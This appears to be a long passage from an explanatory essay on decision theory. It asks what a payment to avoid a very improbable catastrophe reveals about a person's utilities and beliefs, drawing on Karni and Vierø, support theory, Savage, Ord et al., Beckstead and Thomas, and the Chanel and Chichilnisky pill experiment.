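In their example, a patient can take an old medicine or a new one. She knows of two possible outcomes for each, success and failure, and allows for a third, "none of the above", which they call x. This might cover one unknown side effect, many, or none. Each state specifies what both medicines would do, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible states. She can fully describe the four in which each medicine succeeds or fails, but the other five involve x.

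The theory deals with her choices between bets on these states, and requires that someone could settle every bet afterwards. A bet can therefore give her x only in the five states where something unknown turns up, because in the other four nobody would know what to deliver. For the same reason, she cannot be offered x for certain.

Karni and Vierø prove that if her choices satisfy seven axioms, she acts as if she had a probability for each of the nine states, a utility for each known consequence, and a single utility for x. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

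Two comparisons show how an observer could find the numbers. Let success have a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. First, offer the patient a choice between two bets. One gives her success if something unknown turns up and failure otherwise, and the other gives her success with a known probability and failure otherwise. If she is indifferent when the known probability is 3%, she gives the unknown a 3% chance of turning up. Next, offer her two bets that differ only if it does turn up. In that case one gives her failure, while the other gives her success with probability 0.9 and the unknown consequence with probability 0.1. If she is indifferent, then

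0 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × u(x)

so u(x) = −9. The unknown is nine times as far below failure as success is above it. Another patient might find the unknown exciting, and give it a utility above that of success.

An observer can also find out whether a person has such worries. Suppose the patient would rather bet on the new medicine's success than on the old one's, but takes the old one. Her choice would make no sense if she thought success and failure were the only possibilities, but a fear of unknown side effects would explain it if she thinks the new medicine is more likely to have them.

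These results come close to what the five-dollar inference requires, because they assign a utility to something nobody can describe. But if X is undescribed, the theory excludes the gamble in the original puzzle. Suppose a person will receive X if a coin lands heads 1,661 times in a row. If that happens and nobody has discovered anything new, nothing would count as delivering X. The closest bet the theory allows is on whether something unforeseen will happen, and its probability comes from the person's own beliefs.

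The utility of x also applies to the category as a whole. The separability axiom, together with the other axioms, gives x the same utility in all five states. The theory doesn't fit a patient who dreads the unknown effects of a new drug more than those of an old one, though her attitude seems quite reasonable.

When doctors discover and name a side effect, it joins the list of known consequences with its own utility, and x now means "none of the above" for the longer list. The axioms require the relative likelihoods of the states the patient could already describe to stay the same, but the total probability of something unknown can change. It can fall, as when the discovery of a new region of the Earth leaves less to explore, or rise, as when the discovery of atoms suggested that there was more to learn than people had thought. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends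 the theory to choices over long periods.

But no axiom connects the utility of the named side effect to the utility x had before. The patient might give x a utility of −9 and then learn that the side effect is a mild rash. This wouldn't make her inconsistent, because the −9 measured her attitude to not knowing, not the rash.

The theory assumes that a discovery doesn't change how a person ranks gambles between consequences she already knew. The experimental evidence is mixed. Karni and Vierø cite an experiment by Ma and Schipper that found no violation, and another by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov in which people's attitudes to risk changed after they faced a situation with unknown possibilities. Ma and Schipper suggest that the people in the second experiment still suspected further surprises. If so, their attitude to the unknown may have changed, rather than their attitude to risk.

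Other theories of the unknown would undermine the five-dollar inference altogether. In a 2015 model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, as Karni and Vierø summarise it, unforeseen consequences come in two kinds, one better than every ordinary consequence and one worse. The person ranks any action that might bring a bad surprise below every action that can't bring any surprise. If losing five dollars counts as an ordinary consequence, such a person would pay it to avoid a possible bad surprise, however unlikely. They also can't assign the surprise a probability, so we can't divide the five dollars by that probability to infer how bad they consider the surprise.

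### How a description changes the price

Maskin and Tirole's parties and Karni and Vierø's patient respond to consequences regardless of how they are worded. Expected utility theory also requires this, because it assigns utilities to outcomes. If two descriptions of the same outcome lead a person to pay different amounts, no utility function over outcomes fits both payments.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people judge the probability of a description, and that a more detailed description of the same event makes it seem likelier. For example, people give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to a death from "natural causes". Psychologists call this *unpacking*. The theory says that people weigh up the evidence, or *support*, for each description they compare:

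judged probability of H rather than A = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4. The judged probability of a natural death is then 6/10, or 60%. If a longer description of natural causes reminds people of causes they had overlooked and raises the support to 8, the probability becomes 8/12, or about 67%. Unpacking "unnatural causes" instead lowers the judged probability of a natural death.

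Drawing attention to one possibility, such as cancer, seems to be enough to make people think it likelier, even when they can't take the mention of it as a hint. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could take a digit of their own telephone number as a hint, yet the typical estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

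The same effect appears in what people offer to pay. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, asked consumers to make hypothetical insurance purchases, including flight insurance. Bids for cover against death from terrorism were higher than bids for cover against death from any cause, even though the second policy also covers terrorism and so must be worth at least as much.

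An observer could use such bids to estimate utilities. Suppose a traveller would pay $10 for either policy, and both pay the same sum to the traveller's family. The observer thinks the chance of dying on the flight is 1 in a million from any cause and 1 in 10 million from terrorism. Dividing $10 by each probability makes the payout worth at least 10 million dollar units under the broader policy and at least 100 million under the terrorism policy. The payout is the same, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the wording. It would be larger still if the traveller bid more for the terrorism cover, as the consumers did. The belief that a death from terrorism is more terrible doesn't justify the difference, because the broader policy covers that death too, and neither policy prevents it.

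Insurance offers an example of a danger that got little attention while it had no name. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most American property policies covered terrorism because they didn't exclude it. Kunreuther and Pauly report that insurers thought such losses too improbable to change their premiums or reserves. A customer who bought a policy in 2000 was paying for protection against terrorism, but neither side had put a price on it. Dividing the premium by the probability of an attack would have given an observer a large and meaningless number.

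The original puzzle gives X a probability of 10^-500, so describing X in more detail shouldn't make it seem more likely to a payer who accepts that figure. But the wording can still affect what the payer imagines X is. Someone who hears only "the worst thing that could happen" may think of their own death, while someone who also hears a list of horrors may think of everyone being tortured forever. The two may well offer different sums, even though the phrase covers the same outcomes in both cases.

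### Preferences formed by the question

Effects of this kind have led many psychologists to doubt that people have a ready-made value for every outcome. On their view, a person facing an unfamiliar choice *constructs* a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. *Goals and plans in decision making* (Krantz and Kunreuther, 2007) applies this idea to insurance. In its model, people have several goals at once, and the context can affect which ones influence a choice. For example, a traveller might buy flight insurance partly to provide for a family and partly to stop worrying during the flight. Mentioning terrorism in the policy might increase the worry, which buying the policy might then relieve. Krantz and Kunreuther think such a model helps explain why people insure against minor losses, underinsure against catastrophes, and let irrelevant details affect what they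 buy.

People construct some preferences more than others. Someone who has owned a bicycle for years probably knows roughly what losing it would mean to them, and will give similar answers however the question is worded. But people have neither experience nor a description of X, so they have to construct nearly all of their answer from the question. A person might still construct the same preference each time, and an economist could then treat it like any other. The observer would need to check this by asking in different words, and can't do so with a single payment of five dollars.

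Suppose, though, that the payer is consistent and takes the label to mean one of several outcomes, X1, X2 and so on. Let q1, q2 and so on be the probabilities they would give to each if they learned that the event had happened. The disutility of the labelled event is then an average:

D(label) = q1 × D(X1) + q2 × D(X2) + …

If people pay five dollars to remove a 10^-500 chance of the event, the average disutility of its possible outcomes must be at least 5 × 10^500 dollar units. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one outcome must be that bad on its own, however vaguely the event is described.

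Suppose the payer assigns a 50% probability to their own death, with a disutility of 10 million dollar units, and 49% to the destruction of the universe, with Scott Alexander's figure of 5 × 10^30. The last 1% is for something they can't imagine. The first two contribute about 2.5 × 10^30 to the average, which is negligible here. Almost all of the average must therefore come from the last 1%, so the thing they can't imagine must have a disutility of about 5 × 10^502. If we take the payment at face value, it measures this person's attitude to whatever they can't imagine. They might find the same thing far less bad, or far worse, if someone could describe it to them.

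## Does the choice reveal how bad the event is, or how likely it seems?

The figure of 5 × 10^500 dollar units assumes that the payer believes the chance of X is 10^-500. If they think it is higher, the same five dollars imply a smaller disutility, because the payment shows only that

p × D(X) ≥ 5 dollar units

where p is the probability the payer acts on. Someone who privately puts the chance at 10^-12 needs a disutility of only 5 × 10^12, which is 500,000 times as bad as a death worth 10 million dollar units. That would be a terrible event, but it is about the size of a destroyed city, which people can imagine. An observer who sees only the payment can't tell this person from one who believes in a chance of 10^-500. Watching how they react to news doesn't help either. If some piece of evidence makes X ten times as likely, both should now pay up to ten times as much as before.

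### Using bets to measure belief

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later Leonard Savage, tried to separate belief from value by looking at choices between bets that have the same prizes but depend on different events.

Ramsey first looked for an event that the person thinks is as likely as not. It has to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the person doesn't care in itself whether it happens. A coin landing heads will usually do. Suppose a holiday has utility h and a book has utility b, and the person is indifferent between "the holiday if heads, the book if tails" and the reverse. If q is their degree of belief in heads, then

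q × h + (1 − q) × b = q × b + (1 − q) × h

This rearranges to (2q − 1) × (h − b) = 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that q must be 1/2, provided the person isn't indifferent between the two prizes. An observer can work this out without knowing either utility, and can then use the coin to find an outcome halfway between the book and the holiday, another halfway between that and the book, and so on. Once the observer has a scale of utilities, they can measure the person's other beliefs from the bets the person accepts.

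Savage compared events directly. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if a card drawn from a shuffled pack is a heart, they must think the chance of rain is above 1 in 4. An observer can estimate the person's probability of rain more precisely by replacing the card with other draws. The same method could in principle compare X with runs of heads of various lengths. But a $100 prize with a chance of 10^-12 is worth a hundred-millionth of a cent, so the person has almost no incentive to answer carefully.

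### When the prize depends on the event

These comparisons also assume that the prize is worth the same whichever event triggers it. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning $100 if her town floods and winning $100 if she draws one of 2 red balls from an urn of 100. Under Savage's method, this implies that she gives the flood a 2% chance. But if the $100 would be worth twice as much to her after a flood, her indifference implies a chance of only about 1%. Economists use the term *state-dependent utility* when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world.

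Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, shows how general the problem is. Savage's theorem gives each person a unique probability only by adopting the convention that a fixed prize has the same utility in every state, and no choice can test this convention. If we multiply each state's probability by any positive weight, which can differ between states, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 and divide the utilities in each state by that state's weight, the person's ranking of all acts stays the same.

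We can apply this to X, with the utility of the present situation set at zero. If the state in which X happens has a weight of 10^488 and the state in which it doesn't has a weight of 1, the probability of X rises from 10^-500 to about 10^-12, while D(X) falls from 5 × 10^500 to 5 × 10^12. Both descriptions therefore fit the five-dollar payment and every bet the person could make on X. In the second, a dollar received after X is worth 10^488 times less than in the first. That would be odd for a dollar received after rain, but nobody knows what a dollar would be worth after X. If X destroyed everything, a prize payable after X would be worthless, and the person would prefer any other chance of $100 to a bet that paid $100 if X happened. An observer who followed Savage's method would conclude that the person gave X a probability of zero.

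In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin derived expected-utility maximisation from a deliberately weak set of axioms. His system doesn't separate a person's utilities from their probabilities, and choices between acts can't separate them either without an assumption like Savage's.

Karni recovers a unique probability by considering a wider range of choices. In one of his examples, a person gets the result of a cholesterol test and then chooses a diet, an exercise programme and an insurance policy. The diet and exercise change the chance of a heart attack, while the policy changes what the person receives if they have one. Karni looks for "constant utility bets", whose payouts exactly offset the direct effect of being ill or well, and uses them as the fixed prizes that Savage's method requires. This approach is useful for studying insurance, but applying it to X would require payouts that offset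 X itself, and no sum anyone could pay or lose would do that.

A more direct solution is to make X depend on a device whose odds the person trusts, and to ask what they would pay to avoid a draw that brings about X with probability 10^-12. The person whose disutility is 5 × 10^12 would offer five dollars, and the person whose disutility is 5 × 10^500 would offer everything they own. But nobody can run this test, and Karni and Vierø's theory excludes such a draw when nobody can describe X.

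### Does anyone believe in a chance of 10^-500?

The observer could avoid all this if people simply believed the probabilities they were told. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should do so when the probability is very small. A calculation gives the probability of X on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. If A means that the reasoning is sound, the probability to act on is

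P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the report had said 10^-500, the answer would still be one in a million.

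A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk of disaster below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even with only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It did have a gap, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and corrected the argument.

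Scott Alexander and David Gerard's dispute about the Large Hadron Collider, under *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, can be read in the same way. Gerard based his limit of 1 in 3 × 10^22 on the number of similar collisions cosmic rays had already had with the Earth. Alexander, who preferred Rees's 1 in 50 million, answered that black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones made by the collider might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had taken this possibility seriously and ruled it out with a separate argument about dense stars.

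Suppose Gerard's argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and that the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 50,000. The formula gives

P(disaster) ≈ 1/(3 × 10^22) + 1/1,000 × 1/50,000

The first term is negligible, and the second is 1 in 50 million. The two men's figures therefore needn't conflict, since Gerard's may be the chance of disaster if his argument works and Rees's the chance overall. The inputs are chosen to produce Rees's figure, so they are not evidence for it. To defend 1 in 3 × 10^22 as an overall probability, Gerard would have to say that even if his argument failed, the chance of disaster would be no more than about 1 in 3 × 10^19.

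His figure also seems to contain a mistake. By his own count, 3 × 10^22 collisions are about a million times as many as the collider would produce in its working life. The Earth's survival therefore suggests a limit of 1 in 3 × 10^22 on the risk per collision, but only about 1 in a million on the risk from the whole experiment. His conclusion may still be right, because the survival of the stars supports a far lower limit, but the chance of a mistake like this is much higher than 1 in 3 × 10^22.

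Alexander proposed a test of whether anybody really held such a belief. In it, an infallible source says, the day before the collider starts, that humanity will be destroyed the next day. He put the chance of an unforeseen event destroying humanity on any given day at about 1 in 300 million. Someone who gave the collider a 1 in 3 × 10^22 chance of doing so should then think it 100 trillion times likelier that something else will be the cause. Another commenter accused him of tilting his estimates in his own favour, but even if the background risk were a thousand times smaller, the odds would still be 100 billion to one, and few people would switch on the collider with that much confidence.

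The post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, which grew out of this dispute, explains that if you are only 99% sure an argument is sound, it can't reduce the probability you assign to an event by more than a factor of 100. An event that seemed to have a 1-in-10,000 chance before you heard the argument still has a chance of at least one in a million. Physicists sometimes quote much smaller figures. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference, though even 10^-40 is 10^460 times the probability in the puzzle.

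A sensible person wouldn't assign a probability as low as 10^-500 even to a run of 1,661 heads. If they think there is a 1-in-10^12 chance that the coin has two heads, they must give the run a probability of at least 10^-12, and paying five dollars to avoid it implies a disutility of only about 5 × 10^12 dollar units.

There are exceptions. A person with one ticket in a lottery of a billion has about a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, even if they misunderstand how the lottery works, because the misunderstanding is no more likely to favour their ticket than any other. Similarly, if the payer secretly chooses a random sequence of 1,661 heads and tails, the chance that 1,661 coin tosses will match it is about 10^-500. But some machine would have to make X happen when the tosses match, and it might also make X happen by mistake when they don't.

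Alexander accepted that other events could be less likely than 1 in 3 × 10^22, such as the collider producing a hamster in a tutu, on top of Big Ben, that sings "Greensleeves" while duelling with a ghost. A flaw in our physics would hardly make this more likely, so both terms of the formula are tiny. The Earth's destruction is a much less specific event, since any large enough burst of energy would destroy it. "The worst thing that could happen" is vaguer still, which makes a probability of 10^-500 hard to defend.

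Perhaps only the *reduction* in probability has to be 10^-500, because the lower bound on D(X) depends on nothing else. The payer must then believe that the five dollars affect X in no other way. Ord and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they consider whether dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the expected losses balance. That answer is good enough for deciding about pencils, but to believe in a reduction of exactly 10^-500, the payer would need the other effects of spending five dollars to balance to more than 500 decimal places.

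### Four explanations of one refusal

Refusals are just as ambiguous. Suppose a man hears that there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster that would kill a million strangers, and he won't pay five dollars to remove it. If each death were 10 million dollar units to him, the disaster would be 10^13, and he should have been willing to pay about $10,000. (Assume he has that much, and that its loss would be about 10,000 dollar units.)

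His utility might be bounded, so that no disaster is worse than 5 × 10^9 dollar units, or he might treat a one-in-a-billion chance as zero. He might also think the chance is lower than he was told, and a chance below 1 in 2 × 10^12 would justify refusing. This last explanation is more likely when the figure comes from somebody who wants his money than when it comes from a calculation, because the possibility of error usually raises a very small calculated risk.

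The remaining explanation is that he believes the figure but gives it less weight than expected utility theory requires. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility theory* to allow for attitudes of this kind. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, set out its formula, which uses a risk function r to transform the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For a disaster of probability p that would otherwise leave things as they are, the weight on the disaster is

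1 − r(1 − p)

If r(q) = q, the weight is p. A typical risk-averse function is r(q) = q^2, which gives a weight of 2p − p^2, or nearly 2p. A risk-averse man should therefore pay about twice as much as expected utility theory implies. To explain the refusal, we have to assume he is risk-seeking. For example, with r(q) = 2q − q^2, the weight is p^2, or 10^-18, and the weighted disaster amounts to only 0.00001 dollar units.

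One person may believe the chance is p but give it a weight of p^2, while another believes the chance is p^2 and follows expected utility theory, and both will refuse. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes a similar point about rival theories that determine the same preferences but are not psychologically equivalent. Further choices can distinguish the four explanations, at least when the disaster wouldn't affect what money is worth to the man.

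| Explanation | If the disaster becomes far worse | If two risks shrink in proportion | $100 if the disaster happens, or $100 on a trusted one-in-a-billion draw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Still refuses | Ranking stays the same | Indifferent |
| Discounting | Still refuses | Ranking can reverse | Indifferent |
| Lower credence | Pays if it is bad enough | Ranking stays the same | Prefers the draw |
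| Risk-weighted choice | Pays if it is bad enough | Depends on the risk function | Indifferent |

The second-column entries for lower credence and risk-weighted choice rely on the assumptions that disutility has no bound and that the man doesn't find the threat less credible as it gets worse. But komponisto thought a sensible person would find it less credible.

In an example of the shrinking test, the man chooses between a 2-in-10 chance of losing 1,000 dollar units and a 1-in-10 chance of losing 3,000. The expected losses are 200 and 300, so he prefers the first. Dividing both probabilities by 100,000 reduces the expected losses to 0.002 and 0.003, and an expected-utility maximiser still prefers the first risk, with or without a bound. But someone who ignores probabilities below 1.5 in a million switches to the second, because he treats its 1-in-a-million chance of loss as zero while still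 counting the 2-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000.

Risk-weighted choice with a weight of p^2 passes this test, because shrinking both probabilities by the same factor leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. The weighting does change how much the man will pay. If a small probability doubles, he is willing to pay four times as much rather than twice as much.

People may also refuse a bet for reasons unrelated to how bad or how likely the event seems. During the collider dispute, Alexander offered a bet in which Gerard would win one dollar or lose ten thousand. Another participant said he would decline such a bet because collecting a dollar from a distant stranger costs more than a dollar.

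### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

If the man would refuse no matter how bad the disaster was, he faces a paradox that doesn't depend on expected utility theory. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years and less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving.

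Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good such prospects are must have one of three features:

- *Recklessness*: for any sure gain and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize is so large that this chance of it is better than the sure gain.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Intransitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

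The same argument works for harms. The sequence starts with a sure loss of five dollars, and each step makes the harm ten times as bad and multiplies its probability by 0.999. After about 230,000 steps, the probability is 10^-100. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the last prospect is worse than losing five dollars, so one should pay five dollars to avoid it. jsteinhardt would refuse to pay at that probability, however bad the harm, and so must deny either that every step makes things worse or that "worse than" is transitive.

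Rejecting a step is harder than it sounds. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle that gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we could change the rescue mechanism so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except for a 1% chance that the mechanism partly fails and saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. Next, we raise 10,000 to 100,000 and lower 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and nobody is saved if the mechanism fails. If each change was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the original. Yet a timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000.

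Timidity also makes remote events matter. If value has an upper limit, and many happy lives in distant galaxies have brought the world close to it, then helping people here adds almost no value. A bound also doesn't reliably stop people from acting on very unlikely possibilities. Suppose historians in a utopia can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive adds very little. Someone with bounded utility might therefore prefer helping a few people if the conspiracy theory is true to helping everyone alive if it is false.

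The problems with recklessness are at least as serious. A reckless person can rank a gamble above each of its possible results, as in the St Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas show that this happens even without expected utility theory, given transitivity and the principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. On similar assumptions, the reckless person also prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. A civilisation of such people might devote nearly all its resources to searching for infinite value instead of building a utopia, long after becoming almost certain that the search would fail.

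Someone with intransitive preferences might prefer each of the devil's tickets to the one before, but the first to the last. They might then pay a little for every exchange and end up back with the first ticket. Beckstead and Thomas don't examine intransitivity closely and aren't inclined to accept it, though they think it fair to become more sympathetic to it given the problems with the alternatives.

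They also doubt that our reactions to these cases are reliable, partly because people have trouble comprehending such large payoffs. A person who hears about a tiny chance of something enormous may also suspect a trick, a hallucination or a mistake in the evidence. If so, a refusal that looks timid may come from believing the payoff is less likely than stated.

Uncertainty about which theory is right may lead people to recklessness anyway. Suppose a person gives some credence to several theories, and both the person and the theories rank prospects by expected utility. If the person also prefers whatever all the theories agree is better, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with positive weights. If one of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum, except in unusual cases where the theories cancel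 out, which Beckstead and Thomas set aside. The person can avoid this by acting on whichever theory seems most likely, but that means giving up expected utility theory for this kind of uncertainty.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Discounting is the explanation closest to jsteinhardt's remark that things with a probability of 10^-100 "don't actually happen". The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of the idea. It lets a person refuse the mugger without assuming a limit on how bad outcomes can be. It also barely changes ordinary choices. If a coin toss decides between a vast catastrophe and a much larger one, a discounter gives the difference its full value, while someone with bounded utility may care little about it.

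The simplest version, which is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, doesn't work because the probability depends on how narrowly one describes the outcome. A house may have a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down, but a much smaller chance of burning down because of a particular fault in a particular socket at a particular minute. If the owner lists every such fire separately, each falls below the threshold, and the owner ends up ignoring the whole risk.

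Beckstead and Thomas fix this with *tail discounting*. A tail discounter ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends of the ranking, up to a fixed probability, except to break ties. All the fires now count together, so the discounter no longer ignores the risk. Tail discounting is also an extreme form of risk-weighted choice, so some of the arguments for that theory can support it.

The threshold view still treats probabilities near the threshold strangely. Creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one such life with a probability just above it. This seems even worse for harms, because a person would accept a vastly greater harm to bring its probability just below the threshold. The view also permits long shots that are nearly as extreme as those it forbids. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value is unbounded, a 0.000011 chance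 of a large enough prize is still better than any given finite sure gain. Making the threshold vague might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

Ignoring risks below a threshold can also lead to inconsistent choices when a risk repeats. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million could ignore a 1-in-2-million risk of death every day, but over 60 years these risks add up to about 1.1%. Whether they should take a precaution then depends on whether they consider each day separately or all 60 years together, although the danger is the same.

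Discounting small probabilities can make a disutility appear enormous when it is not. Suppose a woman treats any probability below one in a million as zero, and the disutility of her own death is 10 million dollar units. A precaution would reduce her risk of death from 1.0000001 in a million to 0.9999999 in a million. Since she counts the new risk as zero, she is willing to pay about $10, the full value of removing a one-in-a-million risk. The actual reduction is 2 × 10^-13. An observer who divides $10 by this reduction will conclude that the disutility of her death is 5 × 10^13 dollar units, five million times the true figure.

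## Do people's payments follow the probability?

Dividing a payment by a probability measures a person's disutility only if their payments are proportional to the probability. Somebody who would pay $5 to remove a 1-in-a-million chance of X should pay about $10 to remove a 2-in-a-million chance, so that both payments give a disutility of 5 million dollar units. If they would pay $5 in either case, the division gives two different answers for the same event. If they would also pay $5 to remove a 10^-500 chance, it gives 5 × 10^500, and the size of that number comes entirely from the probability the observer happened to ask about.

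### One pill in a billion

In February 1998, members of a research centre for quantitative economics in southern France received an email asking them to imagine choosing and swallowing one of a billion identical pills. One pill contained a poison that was certain to kill them, and the rest had no effect. Survivors would receive a million francs (€152,450), tax-free. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, report that 31 of the 64 people who replied would take a pill and 33 would not.

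Refusing compensation for a risk implies a lower bound on the disutility of the event. Each of the 33 therefore seems to value their own life at more than

€152,450 / 10^-9 ≈ €152 trillion

which was about seven times the world's annual output. Someone with a value of a statistical life of €5 million should have accepted the same risk for half a cent. The calculation does treat the prize as 152,450 times as good as one euro, but diminishing marginal utility makes little difference here. For a person with €100,000 and logarithmic utility, the bound falls only to about 93 trillion.

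A poor grasp of numbers probably doesn't explain the refusals, since 84% of the participants had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Gender, age, income, position and having children didn't predict who refused either.

The researchers repeated the question in January 2009 with 57 of the original 64 people and 63 newer members of the centre. This time, 77 of the 120 refused. Of the 57 who answered twice, 15 had changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had a child in the meantime. One person who switched to no said they now had two children and didn't want to add any risk, however tiny. Another thought the prize had looked more attractive in francs than in euros, though it would buy about as much. A third switched to yes because they took much bigger risks every day for smaller rewards. In a statistical analysis, women, people over 50, and those who gave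 more weight to family or to their perception of the probability were more likely to change their answer, but 15 changes are too few to establish much of a pattern.

The choice was hypothetical, so nobody swallowed a pill or received any money. Chanel and Chichilnisky argue that their colleagues had good reasons to answer seriously, and cite a review of 74 experiments in which financial incentives usually made no difference to average performance. But nobody had to give up a million francs to say no in an email, and we don't know how many of the 33 would have turned down real money.

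Disbelief probably can't explain the refusals on its own. Someone who values their life at €5 million should refuse only if they think the chance of death is above 152,450/5,000,000, or about 3%. It would be strange to conclude from the question that one pill in 33 was poisoned. Chanel and Chichilnisky think it more plausible that the people who refused focused on the frightening outcome and ignored its probability.

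### Giving rare events a weight of their own

Chichilnisky had already developed a theory of choice in which such refusals are rational. She traces the difficulty to an axiom that the economist Kenneth Arrow called *monotone continuity*. Suppose a person prefers option A to option B, and one of the options is then changed to have a terrible result in some set of circumstances. As that set shrinks towards nothing, the axiom requires the person to keep the original preference once the set is small enough. People prefer one cent to nothing, so they must still prefer the cent when it comes with a small enough chance of death. Arrow admitted that this might sound outrageous at first.

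Chichilnisky's theory has three axioms:

- The ranking of options is linear and continuous in their utilities. Two options count as close only if their utilities are close in all circumstances that have a positive probability, however small.
- The ranking is sensitive to rare events. In at least some cases, a change that affects only arbitrarily improbable circumstances can reverse a preference.
- The ranking is sensitive to frequent events, so it can't depend on rare events alone.

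She proved that a ranking satisfies all three if and only if it is a weighted sum of expected utility and a second term that depends only on rare events. When there are finitely many outcomes, the rule resembles

value = λ × expected utility + (1 − λ) × utility of the worst outcome

where λ is between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2015), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, calculate what a rule of this kind implies for the pill, using a life worth $3 million and a prize of $220,000. If λ is below about 0.93, the person refuses however many harmless pills there are. If it is higher, they accept once the chance of death is small enough.

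The five-dollar inference gives a very different result under this rule. If the person keeps the money, the worst outcome is X, and if they pay, the worst outcome is being five dollars poorer. They therefore pay if

D(X) ≥ 5 / (λp + 1 − λ)

With λ = 0.99, the lower bound is about 500 dollar units whether the probability is 10^-9 or 10^-500. A person who pays to avoid X might therefore consider it no worse than a loss of that size.

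This rule is difficult to apply to the pill because everybody already has some chance of dying today, whether or not they play the game. If death is the worst outcome either way, the second term is the same for both options, and the rule recommends whatever expected utility theory recommends. To explain the refusals, we have to assume that people considered the pill in isolation from every other danger in their lives, which the participant who switched to yes had stopped doing.

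The pill question also can't show that anyone violates monotone continuity, because a person who assigns death a large but finite disutility could refuse at one in a billion and accept at one in a quadrillion. Blasco and Chichilnisky write that some participants would refuse at any probability, but Chanel and Chichilnisky report asking only about one in a billion. The changes of mind don't contradict expected utility theory either, since becoming a parent can make one's own death a worse outcome.

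An earlier experiment, also hypothetical, provides a better comparison because the same people answered questions with and without a catastrophe. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, asked 50 students to choose between gambles on how many months they would spend locked in a room, unable to communicate with anyone and with nothing interesting to do. The researchers used these choices to estimate each student's utilities and response to probabilities. They then introduced a detention of 40 years. Everyone's earlier answers fitted the standard framework, but 52% of the students gave answers about the 40 years that didn't. Both groups' answers are compatible with Chichilnisky's theory, but this is weak evidence for it because a free choice of λ lets the theory accommodate a wide range of answers.

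### Can risk aversion explain the refusals?

Blasco and Chichilnisky found that ordinary risk aversion can account for some people's choices in the pill experiment, though they had set out to show that it couldn't. They treat life as a form of wealth, l. Someone who accepts the offer has l plus the prize if they survive and leaves only the prize if they die. Using the utility function u(x) = −e^(−γx), where a higher γ means more risk aversion, they find values of γ at which someone whose life is worth between $1.7 million and $7 million would be indifferent to the offer. Chanel and Chichilnisky say that most estimates of the value of a life fall in this range.

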